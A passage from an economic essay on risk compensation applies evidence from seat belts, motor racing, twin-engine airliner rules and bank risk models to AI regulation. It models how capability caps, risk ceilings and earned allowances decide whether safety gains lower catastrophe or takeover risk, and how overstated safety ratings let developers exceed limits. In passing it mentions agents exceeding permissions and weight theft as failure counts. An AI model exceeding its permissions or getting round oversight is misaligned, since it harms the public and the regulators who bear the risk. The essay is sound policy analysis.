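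The same sequence explains some of the earlier disagreement. Garbacz found almost no offset in 1985, but published papers in the early 1990s that supported compensation. Cohen and Einav reproduced the result of one of those later papers when they used the simple comparison, but not when they used the better ones.

Cohen and Einav estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, well below the 5,536 that the federal government expected. They attributed the gap to the government's method, rather than to riskier driving offsetting half or more of the benefit. The government had estimated the effect of belts from belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from belt use on the road in general.

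In the study's linear estimate, deaths outside cars rise by about 13% of the amount by which deaths inside cars fall. This isn't statistically significant, because the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to roughly 40%. The logarithmic estimate is slightly negative, which would mean that belts made other people a little safer, but it isn't significant either. The offset for people outside cars was therefore small and perhaps zero, though a moderate one would also fit the data. The figure of 136 lives is net, so it already includes any extra danger that drivers created for themselves.

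In the logarithmic version, however, primary enforcement laws were associated with a rise of almost 9% in deaths among people outside cars, which is consistent with risk compensation. The rise disappears in the linear version, and Cohen and Einav thought it had some other cause, which they couldn't identify.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019, adding a period in which 21 more states moved to primary enforcement. Primary laws cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Most estimates showed no effect on people outside cars, and the puzzling 9% rise was no longer significant once the later years were added. They did find some support for compensation when they gave populous states more weight. In three of four specifications, a switch from secondary to primary enforcement then came with more deaths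 outside cars. The evidence for a small offset is therefore good but not conclusive.

Trammell's explanation for why racing and ordinary travel differ applies to seat belts. Most people driving to work already go about as fast as the traffic, the road and the police allow. A seat belt makes a crash more survivable but doesn't remove those limits, so drivers can't go much faster.

### Stock car racing

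Racing drivers always have a use for more speed. NASCAR, the main American stock car series, also avoids many of the difficulties of research on ordinary roads. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) notes that the cars are similar, NASCAR requires the safety equipment, the drivers are all very good, and they mostly don't race in the wet. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel said that he and Nesbit could in effect watch the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

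In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) used race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 and found that NASCAR drivers drove more recklessly in safer cars. According to Jayski's *Study* (2007), a summary on a NASCAR news site, accidents rose but total injuries still fell, because the extra recklessness did not cancel the benefit of the equipment. The offset, meaning the share of the safety benefit lost to recklessness, was therefore between 0 and 1.

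The summary also predicted that crashes would settle at a higher rate once drivers had got used to the Car of Tomorrow, a safer vehicle that NASCAR was about to introduce. Andrew Maness later examined 662 races from 1994 to 2013. He estimated that the new car, together with head-and-neck restraints and energy-absorbing track walls, increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%. More generally, a 10% improvement in driver safety raised recklessness by as much as 3.8%. If that means 10% fewer injuries per wreck and 3.8% more wrecks, total injuries would fall by about 6.6% instead of 10%, so the extra wrecks would offset roughly a third of the safety gain.

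Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, treated a rule requiring racing drivers to wear head-and-neck restraints as a natural experiment. The rule nearly eliminated serious injuries to drivers. However, Pope and Tollison found strong evidence that it also led to more accidents on the track and more danger for pit crews and spectators, whom the restraints did not protect.

In racing, too, riskier behaviour can completely offset safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, which covers Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers' response was larger when the analysis considered only changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. This casts some doubt on an argument in the climbing paper by Cappelen and colleagues,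 which favours safety measures that limit the damage from a fall, such as a net, because racing drivers seem to respond to such measures by taking more risks than usual.

The racing results come from a small, unusual group of people who are paid to take risks, and the size of the effect surely depends on that. But the results do establish that risk compensation exists. When people want to do more of a dangerous activity, know how much protection they have, and can increase the activity immediately, they offset part of the protection by doing more.

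### Twin-engine airliners

Regulators limit how far airliners can fly from land. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if that engine fails too, it can only glide. American rules from 1953 therefore kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they can fly on one engine. Direct ocean crossings generally required three or four engines as a result. By the 1980s jet engines had become far more reliable, and two engines cost less to run than four.

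In 1985 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to let approved twin-engine airliners fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, which opened most of the North Atlantic to them. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988, and in 2011 it approved versions of the Boeing 777 for 330 minutes. The scheme is known as ETOPS, for extended-range twin-engine operations.

The permission depends on how often engines shut down in flight. Under the FAA's current rules, which date from 2007, the worldwide average shutdown rate for an aircraft type over a rolling twelve months must not exceed a set limit. The limit is lower for longer permitted distances.

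| Minutes from an airport | In-flight shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine fails on the longest diversion | Double failures per billion flight-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 180 | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 | 2.4 |
| 330 | 0.01 | 1 in 18,000 | 1.1 |

The last two columns are calculated by assuming that engines fail independently and exactly as often as the rule permits, and that every diversion takes the maximum time. For example, at 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, one of the two engines fails 40 times per million flight-hours, and the other then has a 0.006% chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 double failures per billion flight-hours.

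On these assumptions the offset is small. Moving from the 120-minute to the 180-minute engine standard would have cut double failures from 10 to 1.6 per billion flight-hours if the permitted diversion time had stayed the same. The extra hour adds 0.8, so the offset is about 0.1. Going from 180 to 330 minutes gives an offset of about 0.3. The offset is small because a double failure requires two engines to fail, so halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter, while doubling the diversion time only doubles it. The FAA tightened the standard fast enough that each longer permission came with a lower risk per hour than the one before.

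The result is different if we also count wider use. At the limits in the table, about four times as many flight-hours at 180 minutes would produce the same total number of double failures as at 120. Twins now fly most long ocean routes, so their hours have grown by much more than that. But many of those flights replaced flights by aircraft with three or four engines, and modern engines fail much less often than the rules allow, so total risk hasn't necessarily risen.

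In four decades, no twin-engine aircraft on an ETOPS flight has crashed because its engines failed independently. The closest call, in which both failures had a shared cause, came in August 2001. An Air Transat Airbus A330 flying from Toronto to Lisbon lost both engines over the Atlantic after a fuel leak, which began with a mismatched part fitted during maintenance. The pilots glided to an airfield in the Azores, and all 306 people survived. Multiplying the two engines' failure rates doesn't account for a leak that can drain the fuel for both. The FAA deals with shared causes separately, through rules on maintenance, fuel and design. In 2007 it extended some of the requirements to passenger aircraft with more than two engines, because a cargo fire three hours from land is dangerous regardless of the number of engines.

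Permission usually rests on a lot of evidence. Approval by service experience requires at least 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that should include about five shutdowns, enough to tell a good engine from a bad one. Fifty twin-engine planes flying ten hours a day would reach that total in about eight months. Boeing instead used intensive testing before service to get 180-minute approval for the 777 before its first passenger flight in 1995. Critics thought this defeated the purpose of earning permission through experience. But the FAA could still check the test results, because shutdowns would soon have shown up in service if the tests had been misleading.

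Airlines also have little use for permission to fly even farther from a diversion airport. A twin-engine jet can fly most of the routes anyone wants with a 180-minute limit, and almost all of them with a 330-minute limit, so passengers would keep nearly all of the safety benefit of an even more reliable engine.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks fund most of their lending with borrowed money, including deposits. Regulators make them fund a minimum share with their shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. More capital makes a bank safer and, in the bank's view, less profitable. Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, dates from 1988 and required the same share of capital for every loan to an ordinary company. This was a flaw, because a bank could switch to riskier companies and charge them more interest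 without holding more capital.

The second agreement, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this. A bank could use its own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and hold less capital against borrowers with a lower estimate. This is close to an earned allowance, because a bank that showed lower risk could lend more with the same capital.

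To get permission, a bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined the model before they let the bank apply it to a set of loans. The bank then had to check the model every year and adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the data applied, but they were the largest and made about half of the loans.

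Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the estimates by comparing loans under the new system with loans under the old one. Supervisors approved models gradually, so for several years the same bank had both kinds. It had to estimate default risk for both, but the estimate affected its capital only under the new system. Many companies also borrowed from two of these banks, one of which had moved the loan to the new system while the other was still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default on anything in the coming year, so their estimates should have been similar.

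Banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower under the new system, where the estimates determined the bank's capital. In every year from 2008 to 2012, loans under the new system defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. For loans still under the old system, the same banks' estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The financial crisis hit both groups of loans, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

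Banks underestimated default risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. Under the Basel formula, cutting a low default estimate saves more capital than cutting a high one by the same amount. Among the quarter of loans that looked safest, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. In the riskiest quarter, actual defaults exceeded the estimates by only about a fifth. Banks with little capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty.

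Behn and colleagues found that most of the problem came from loans made after the reform. The risk estimates for existing loans didn't suddenly drop when those loans moved to the new system. The likely mechanism is that banks stopped putting unfavourable soft information, such as doubts about a company's management, into the models. The paper doesn't accuse the banks of fraud, but they seem to have known that the new loans were riskier than the models estimated. They charged higher interest on loans under the new system, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, although the interest figures cover only a small part of the sample.

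If capital requirements had been based on actual defaults, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans. In the group that looked safest, they needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending, when they should have needed €6.10. Banks that adopted the new system used the lower requirements to increase their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't, especially to companies with low reported risk, where the estimates were least accurate.

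An offset can't be calculated here, because the formula requires a safety gain and there is little sign of one. Measured risk fell without a fall in actual risk, and the banks lent more with less capital behind each loan. The supervisors had false confidence, while the banks apparently had a good idea of the actual risk. Behn and colleagues accept that other interpretations are possible, and they don't weigh the damage against the benefits of more lending. Three other research groups have confirmed the pattern in different settings. The later Basel III rules limit how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital.

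At the rates that Behn and colleagues report, more than a thousand of these loans defaulted every year, so supervisors had ample data to see that the estimates were too low. An aircraft's permission depends directly on engine shutdowns that airlines around the world have counted, whereas a bank's capital depended on its own forecast, which was later checked against actual defaults. Despite that check, the forecasts stayed too low for at least five years.

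### What carries over to AI developers

| Case | Offset | Who bore the added risk | Frequent outcomes to check against | Near the limit of useful activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety rules | About 1 in Peltzman's estimate, little or none in later ones | Pedestrians, by his account | Yes, road deaths | Mostly |
| Seat belt laws | Probably near 0; up to about 0.4 possible | No clear sign that anyone did | Yes, road deaths | Mostly |
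| Motor racing | Perhaps a third in NASCAR, about 1 in early Formula One | Drivers, pit crews, spectators | Yes, wrecks and injuries | No |
| Twin-engine airliners | About 0.1 to 0.3 per flight-hour, on paper | Passengers and crew | Yes, engine shutdowns | Yes, at 180 minutes or more |
| Bank risk models | None to calculate, as actual risk hadn't fallen | Deposit insurers and taxpayers, as well as shareholders | Yes, loan defaults | No |

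These cases don't support a general law that people restore the old level of risk. Most of the better estimates put the offset between 0 (riskier behavior cancels none of the safety gain) and 1 (it cancels all of it), so safety measures usually help, but somewhat less than their designers hoped. Without other information about AI, we should probably expect the same there. But AI developers differ from ordinary motorists in ways that should raise the estimated offset.

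A motorist who buckles up may never think about driving faster. An AI company is much more like a racing team or a bank. It decides what to train and release in meetings, using forecasts of revenue and risk, and it has staff whose job is to find out what its safeguards make possible. It therefore can't be counted on to overlook the extra room to scale that it has earned. German banks wanted to move every loan to the new system as soon as their supervisors would let them, and they lent more after the move.

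AI developers are also far from the point where more capability stops being useful, because a more capable model can take over work that its predecessor couldn't do. Airlines reached the equivalent point with flight range, because the Earth's size limits how far anyone needs to fly.

Much of the harm would fall on people outside the AI company. Reckless NASCAR drivers also endangered their pit crews, but they risked their own lives too. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the company's staff, but a cyberattack or an epidemic that a model made possible could kill thousands of strangers and leave the company's leaders unharmed. The leaders would then have less reason to preserve a safety gain instead of using it up by scaling further.

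A company that cares little about outsiders may never have been holding back for their sake, in which case the offset would be zero, as it is for Trammell's developer at full speed. Harm to outsiders becomes so important when a binding rule limits the company. The airline and bank regulators were restraining companies that wanted to go further, and when the regulators relaxed the limit, the companies went further. With AI, too, a rule that protects outsiders creates a restraint that a later demonstration of safety can loosen. How much risk then returns depends heavily on how the rule is written, and ETOPS shows that a regulator can write one under which each extension of the limit is safer than the last.

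ETOPS will be hard to copy, though, because it relies on evidence from experience. Suppose a regulator wanted to confirm from experience alone that a developer's hazard was below 1% a month. If n months pass without a catastrophe, the usual statistical rule of thumb gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the monthly hazard. Getting that limit below 1% takes 300 months, or 25 years, with the same models and safeguards throughout. Confirming a hazard below 0.01% a year, the top of the range that IAPS suggested for classifying models, would take about 30,000 years. Pooling data from ten similar companies would reduce this to about 3,000 years.

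Aviation also estimates danger without waiting for crashes, by counting engine shutdowns, which are common and usually harmless. AI companies could count their own common and mostly harmless failures, such as models answering dangerous requests they should have refused, attempts to steal model weights, or agents exceeding their permissions. But nobody knows how many wrongly answered requests it takes to produce a catastrophe, and the number could change with every more capable model. An engineer can say roughly how many shutdowns it takes to produce a double failure, because the second engine has the same failure rate as the first and the diversion lasts a known number of hours. Copies of one AI model also share their flaws, so they may fail from a common cause, as the engines did after the leak on the Air Transat flight, rather than independently. An allowance for AI would have to depend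 on someone's estimate of the danger, and the developer, which has the most information about its own models, would be in much the same position as the German banks.

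## How the permission rule decides where a safety gain goes

In Trammell's model, only the developer's own fear of a catastrophe limited its capability. Now suppose that a regulator sets a limit below what the developer would choose, and that the regulator measures hazard correctly, which the German bank supervisors failed to do with default risk. The developer then builds as much capability as the rule permits, so the rule determines how much of a safety gain ends up lowering risk.

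### Four rules on one scale

In the earlier example, hazard in percent per month was capability divided by safety, C/S, and the developer started with both at 1. Let the regulator permit a hazard of S^b, where b is a number of its choosing. Capability is hazard times safety, so the permitted capability is

C = S^b × S = S^(1 + b)

The exponent b sets how the risk limit responds to safety. If b is negative, the limit tightens as the developer gets safer. If b is zero, the limit stays where it was, and if b is positive, it loosens. When the developer doubles its safety, four values of b give these results:

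| Rule | b | Capability | Hazard per month | Chance of catastrophe within a year | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability cap | −1 | 1 | 0.5% | 5.8% | 0 |
| Gain-splitting rule | −0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71% | 8.2% | 0.41 |
| Fixed risk ceiling | 0 | 2 | 1% | 11.4% | 1 |
| Earned allowance | 0.5 | 2.83 | 1.41% | 15.7% | 1.83 |

The gain-splitting rule divides the doubling into two equal factors of 1.41. The developer gets 1.41 times the capability, and the hazard to everyone else falls by a factor of 1.41. The rule's offset is 0.41 rather than 0.5 because the offset is calculated from percentage points of hazard, while the rule splits the gain proportionally.

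The difference in hazard between the rules grows as safety improves. After four doublings, S is 16, meaning the developer is 16 times as safe at any given capability as when it started. The monthly hazard is then 0.06% under the capability cap, 0.25% under the splitting rule, 1% under the risk ceiling and 4% under the earned allowance. At 4% a month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is about 39%.

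This is only an illustration, since no regulator has adopted an exponent and nobody knows how to tell when an AI company has doubled its safety. But the scale is useful for interpreting rules written in other terms. A conditional scaling commitment has a b of zero if it requires safety 2 for capability 2, and a b of −0.5 if it requires safety 4 for the same capability.

The American rules for twin-engine airliners also fit on the scale, if capability means the permitted flying time from an airport. For the same flying time, the engine standard for 180 minutes cut the risk of a double engine failure to about a sixth of its level under the 120-minute standard. In return, airlines could fly 1.5 times as far from an airport, which makes b about −0.8. For the step from 180 to 330 minutes, b is about −0.6. In both steps, regulators let airlines use some of the safety gain from better engines to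 fly farther from an airport, but less than half of it.

### Paying developers to be safer

A capability cap preserves the whole safety gain, but it gives the developer no extra capability for making that gain. Under the other rules, a developer that doubles its safety gets 41%, 100% or 183% more capability. If developers do safety work mainly for this reward, a cap could lead them to make smaller safety gains.

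Suppose a developer does safety work only for the reward, and doubles its safety 2 × (1 + b) times. It never doubles its safety under the cap, and doubles it once, twice or three times under the other rules.

| Rule | Safety | Capability | Hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability cap | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Gain-splitting rule | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71% |
| Fixed risk ceiling | 4 | 4 | 1% |
| Earned allowance | 8 | 22.6 | 2.83% |

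The splitting rule now gives the lowest hazard. The earned allowance produces the most safety work and also the most risk, because the developer receives more than it put in.

The answer changes if the developer has other reasons to be safe. Suppose it would double its safety twice without any reward and responds to rewards as before. The cap then leaves a hazard of 0.25%, compared with 0.35% under the splitting rule, so the cap is better. AI companies do have other reasons, because customers want reliable models and staff presumably care about their own safety. Nobody knows how much safety work those reasons would produce under a strict cap.

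If b is zero or above, the rule never brings this developer's hazard below its starting level, however strongly developers respond to rewards. Someone who cares only about reducing that hazard should therefore want a negative b. Arguments for a risk ceiling or an earned allowance need some other justification, such as the benefits of more capable AI, or safety methods that spread to other companies, provided those companies don't offset the gains by scaling too.

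### If hazard rises faster, or the limit is too loose

Dividing capability by safety assumes that doubling capability doubles hazard. If hazard instead rises with the square of capability, it equals C²/S. A regulator that limits hazard directly can keep the same rule. Doubling safety still leads to the hazards in the first table, and only the permitted capabilities shrink, to 1, 1.19, 1.41 and 1.68.

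Rules that limit capability directly, like the thresholds in company policies, have a bigger problem. If they had been written on the belief that hazard was C/S, they would still permit capabilities of 1, 1.41, 2 and 2.83 after safety doubled, and the hazards would be 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%. The rule meant to split the gain would act as a risk ceiling, and the rule meant as a risk ceiling would double the risk. Only the fixed cap would preserve the whole gain as intended.

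The exponent also matters only when the limit binds. In Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation*, the developer with k = 1 wants a capability of S − 1 without a limit. The splitting rule permits √S. At S = 2 the developer wants 1 and could have 1.41, so the rule has no effect. At S = 4 it wants 3 and gets 2, which raises its chance of survival from 47% to 61%. At S = 10 it wants 9 and gets 3.16, which raises its chance of survival from 41% to 73%. Where the limit binds, further safety work therefore raises survival instead of lowering it.

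A ceiling that held C/S at 1 would never bind on this developer, since S − 1 is always less than S, so survival would fall just as it would with no regulator. The regulator would need a lower ceiling to change anything. To avoid compensation, Trammell suggests pushing for a policy that both improves safety and caps capability, which is the b = −1 case.

The limit may also fail to bind because a lack of money stops the developer first, which keeps the hazard below the ceiling. If a developer can't afford the chips to go beyond capability 1.5, doubling its safety under a 1% ceiling leaves the hazard at 0.75%, even if the rule permits more capability.

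### How quickly a developer may use its permission

In the analysis so far, the developer moves to its new limit at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a rule that also controls how fast the developer scales. Their regulator faces a firm that may know more about the technology than the regulator does and may care less about the harm. Neither can undo an increase in scale, but both can learn whether the technology is dangerous by scaling it up or by waiting.

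Using only its own information, the regulator works out how far it would scale in each period if it ran the technology itself. It caps the firm at that level and updates the cap as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the firm privately learns and however much more it likes risk than society does. A firm will scale more slowly than the cap allows only if it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping, and in their model this never leaves society worse off.

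They also show that the moving cap is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace partway through. An earned allowance could easily fail that test. Once the developer has finished its safety work, a regulator that cares about risk would rather keep the whole safety gain than allow the promised scaling, and a developer that foresees this may not do the work. But the model leaves open whether regulators should promise rewards, because its firm does no safety work that a reward could encourage. In one extension, the harms become fixable over time, perhaps through safety research, and a moving cap is still the best rule.

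### Limits for each developer and limits for all of them

Suppose three developers each have capability 1 and safety 1, and each cause a hazard of 1% a month. Together they cause about 3%. One doubles its safety and earns an allowance of 1.41%.

If the other two developers keep their limits, the total rises to 3.41%. If the regulator holds the total at 3%, they have 1.59% left between them, or 0.79% each. Their own safety hasn't changed, so they have to cut their capability by about a fifth, perhaps by withdrawing a model from some of its users. They and their customers would surely object, and under that pressure the regulator might well let the total rise.

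Separate limits also let the total grow with the number of companies. A fourth developer with its own 1% brings the total to 4%, and a company that split itself into two could claim two allowances. A regulator also can't count on each company to watch the total. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three companies that each bear only part of the hazard their speed adds.

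Holding the total fixed makes an earned allowance much easier to defend. If all three developers double their safety, separate earned allowances add up to 4.24%, while under a fixed total each developer goes back to 1%. A developer can get a bigger share only by being safer than its rivals, and the safest developer produces the most capability for each unit of risk. If the safer developer gets 1.41% and the others get 0.79% each, total capability is 4.41, compared with 4 if each had 1%. Society gets more capability for the same total risk, although the safer developer has 64% of that capability instead of half.

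The same choice arises inside a single company. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a company's risk tolerance as a budget that it can divide among capabilities. A company that wants to concentrate on coding might set aside more of the budget for the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Suppose it allows a risk of 0.5% a month from cyberattacks and 0.5% from biological weapons. If better protection then halves the risk from cyberattacks, the company could build a model with more dangerous knowledge of biology and let the biological risk rise to 0.75%. The total would still be 1%, but an epidemic would be more likely. Separate limits for each kind of harm would prevent this.

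A limit on one country's developers can raise the risk for the world. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that keeps racing. In the model, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The ceiling slows the leader mostly at high capability, which gives the follower time to catch up where the technology is most dangerous.

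### Monthly limits and total limits

A ceiling on monthly hazard doesn't limit the risk that builds up over time. At 1% a month, the level that forecasters give as an example for each company in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the chance of a catastrophe is

1 − 0.99^12 = 11.4% over 12 months

1 − 0.99^30 = 26.0% over 30 months

With three developers and a total risk of 3% a month, the chances are 31% and 60%. If a developer stays at its ceiling and uses each safety gain to increase capability, these chances keep rising over time, even though the monthly risk does not.

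The regulator could instead limit the developer's total risk over its lifetime. A limit of 11.4%, for example, allows 12 months of operation at a monthly hazard of 1%, or 24 months at 0.5%. After doubling its safety, the developer can operate for twice as long at the same capability, or at twice the capability for the same 12 months. Under a monthly ceiling, it could operate at twice the capability indefinitely.

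Once a developer has used up a lifetime budget, however, its hazard must fall to zero, even though its existing models remain dangerous. The budget also counts past risks, which is odd because a developer that has used it up without an accident is no more dangerous from now on than a new company with identical models and safeguards. Such a developer would ask for a fresh budget, and many regulators would find it hard to refuse.

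A monthly risk ceiling that tightens on a schedule avoids both problems. If the limit starts at 1% a month and halves every year, the total chance of a catastrophe stays below about 21%, however long the developer operates. The developer has to double its safety every year to keep its current capability, and it can scale only if its safety improves faster.

### Gan's model of a ceiling with a deadline

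A regulator may also have to limit delay, because slowing companies down could let a foreign rival overtake them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a deadline for reaching each level of capability. This depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides.

In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, which get 45%, 50% and 5% at full speed. The company's total computing power doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. Capability ranges from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research doubles its speed, and an AI system at the end of the range makes research ten times as fast as one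 at the start. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to cross the range and covers the upper half in the last three months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that protects every later model. The hazard is

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−knowledge)

State hazard is how much state risk builds up per month, and step hazard is how much step risk builds up per unit of capability gained. The e^(−knowledge) term corresponds to 1/S in the simpler example, so each additional 0.69 of knowledge doubles safety and halves the hazard.

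Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12-month limit represents the rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

With no safety knowledge, the most capable model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which would make a catastrophe within one month about 94% likely. To get under the ceiling, the company must cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes 5.8 halvings.

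At Gan's fitted value for the productivity of safety research, a month at the usual 5% share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, it would learn only about 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. Each halving of the hazard would take 2.9 months, and the 5.8 halvings would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as the fitted value, the company could not keep both promises under any rule.

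That is a bare minimum, because a company that devotes everything to safety research never develops the final model. Gan therefore looks for a workable policy and finds one called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and its capability doesn't change. It then follows the full-speed schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can keep up with the old schedule using 12.5% of the total instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research.

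Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy could succeed. At 0.69, the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get no service for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of learning at the start would also leave an 8% risk, and the five-year loss would be 4.1%.

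### The same ceiling with very different risk

The ceiling by itself explains little of that improvement. Gan also simulates a company that goes at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research. In the table, every policy except full speed delays capability by up to 12 months, and the productivity of safety research is set to its fitted value.

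| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% |
| Slow down only when the ceiling binds | 64.5% |
| Fixed shares, with 7.7% for capability research and 25% for safety | 16% |
| Learn-then-replay | 2% |

If a company slows down only when required, its hazard reaches the ceiling after about 13 months and stays there for most of the next 17. Whenever the company's knowledge grows, the ceiling permits a faster advance, and the company speeds up. This is the b = 0 rule, with an offset of 1 while the limit binds. The company using learn-then-replay has the same permission but leaves most of it unused. Its hazard reaches the ceiling only if safety research is 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value, and then only at the last step.

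With fixed shares, the company's capability depends on the date, not on how much it has learned about safety. The company therefore keeps each further safety gain in full, as it does under a capability cap that rises on a timetable. By Gan's formulas, the hazard under fixed shares ends at about 7.7% a month, well over the 4.9% ceiling, but the total risk is a quarter of that for the company that obeyed the ceiling throughout. A regulator checking only the monthly hazard would therefore prefer the ceiling, despite its much higher total risk.

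The comparison is somewhat unfair to ceilings because the fixed shares also put much more computing power into safety research from the first day, and because Gan chose settings that produce equal delays rather than the best settings for each rule. If safety research improves with the amount of computing power it gets, and not just its share, the ceiling does slightly better than the fixed shares.

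When safety research is weak, though, a ceiling can do worse than no rule. At a quarter of the fitted research productivity, the company has to move so slowly to stay under the ceiling that it misses the deadline by more than three years. Gan adjusts the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75% risk, and the ceiling raises that risk to 95%. The company runs a lower risk each month but for many more months, and it learns too little in the extra time to make up for the longer exposure. Fixed shares still lower the risk by 15 percentage points in that case.

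A regulator could also directly minimise the total hazard over the whole period, while limiting how much service customers lose. Gan (2026) models this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying capability.

### Judgments behind the numbers

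The inputs to these results are judgments rather than measurements. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and the rival's year of catching up from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also fits the productivity of safety research to that example, which supposes that a good regulatory regime could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have that effect.

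Other people put the danger far lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher said 5% to 10%. Rerunning the model at 25%, 10% and 5% gives the same minimum productivities, 0.57 and 0.69, because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the estimate of danger, to about 1% a month in total when the full-speed risk is 25%. Keeping the ceiling at 4.9% with these lower estimates would be a much weaker promise, and the paper doesn't study that case.

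The results are more sensitive to whether early safety research still works on later models. In the main scenario that research carries over perfectly, so a year spent studying the first model protects the last one just as well. If half of the knowledge is lost along the way, learn-then-replay requires safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value, so a regulator who trusted the fitted value would promise something this policy can't deliver. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the most capable model is finished, for example because a model still under human control could help align its successors.

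## When the evidence overstates how safe a developer is

So far we have assumed that the regulator measures hazard correctly. A real regulator has to rely on test results, company reports and the opinions of people who have looked inside the company. It therefore gives permission based on how safe a developer looks, even though the chance of a catastrophe depends on its actual safety. Errors in this evidence tend not to cancel out, because a rule that rewards high safety scores gives the most room to scale to developers whose scores are too high.

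### The safest-looking developer

Suppose a regulator rates the safety of many developers on a scale of doublings. Half of the variation in the ratings reflects real differences in safety, and the other half is error, such as a test that happened to miss a developer's weak spot. A developer rated four times as safe as average is two doublings above it. The best guess is that one of those doublings is real and the other is luck, so the developer is probably about twice as safe as average.

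An average developer has capability 1, safety 1 and a hazard of 1% a month. Under a 1% ceiling, the developer whose safety is rated 4 may scale to capability 4. But its actual safety is about 2, so its hazard is about 2% a month, twice the limit. This can happen without cheating or a biased test because, even when ratings are too high and too low equally often, the overestimates are concentrated among the highest ratings.

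A developer rated a quarter as safe as average is probably safer than that, at about half the average. The regulator still limits it to capability 0.25, so its hazard is only about 0.5%. This lower hazard doesn't offset the higher hazard from the developer rated 4. If real safety and error each have a standard deviation of one doubling, the average hazard across all developers is about 1.27%, and the developer rated 4 has a 92% chance of exceeding the ceiling.

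The four rules from the previous section all let through twice the intended hazard for this developer:

| Rule | Permitted capability at a rating of 4 | Hazard if the rating is right | Hazard at the likely safety of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability cap | 1 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Gain-splitting rule | 2 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Fixed risk ceiling | 4 | 1% | 2% |
| Earned allowance | 8 | 2% | 4% |

When the evidence overstates how safe a developer is, the gain-splitting rule works like a risk ceiling, and the risk ceiling works like a generous earned allowance. Under the capability cap, the developer still causes less risk than an average one, because its safety rating doesn't affect how far it may scale.

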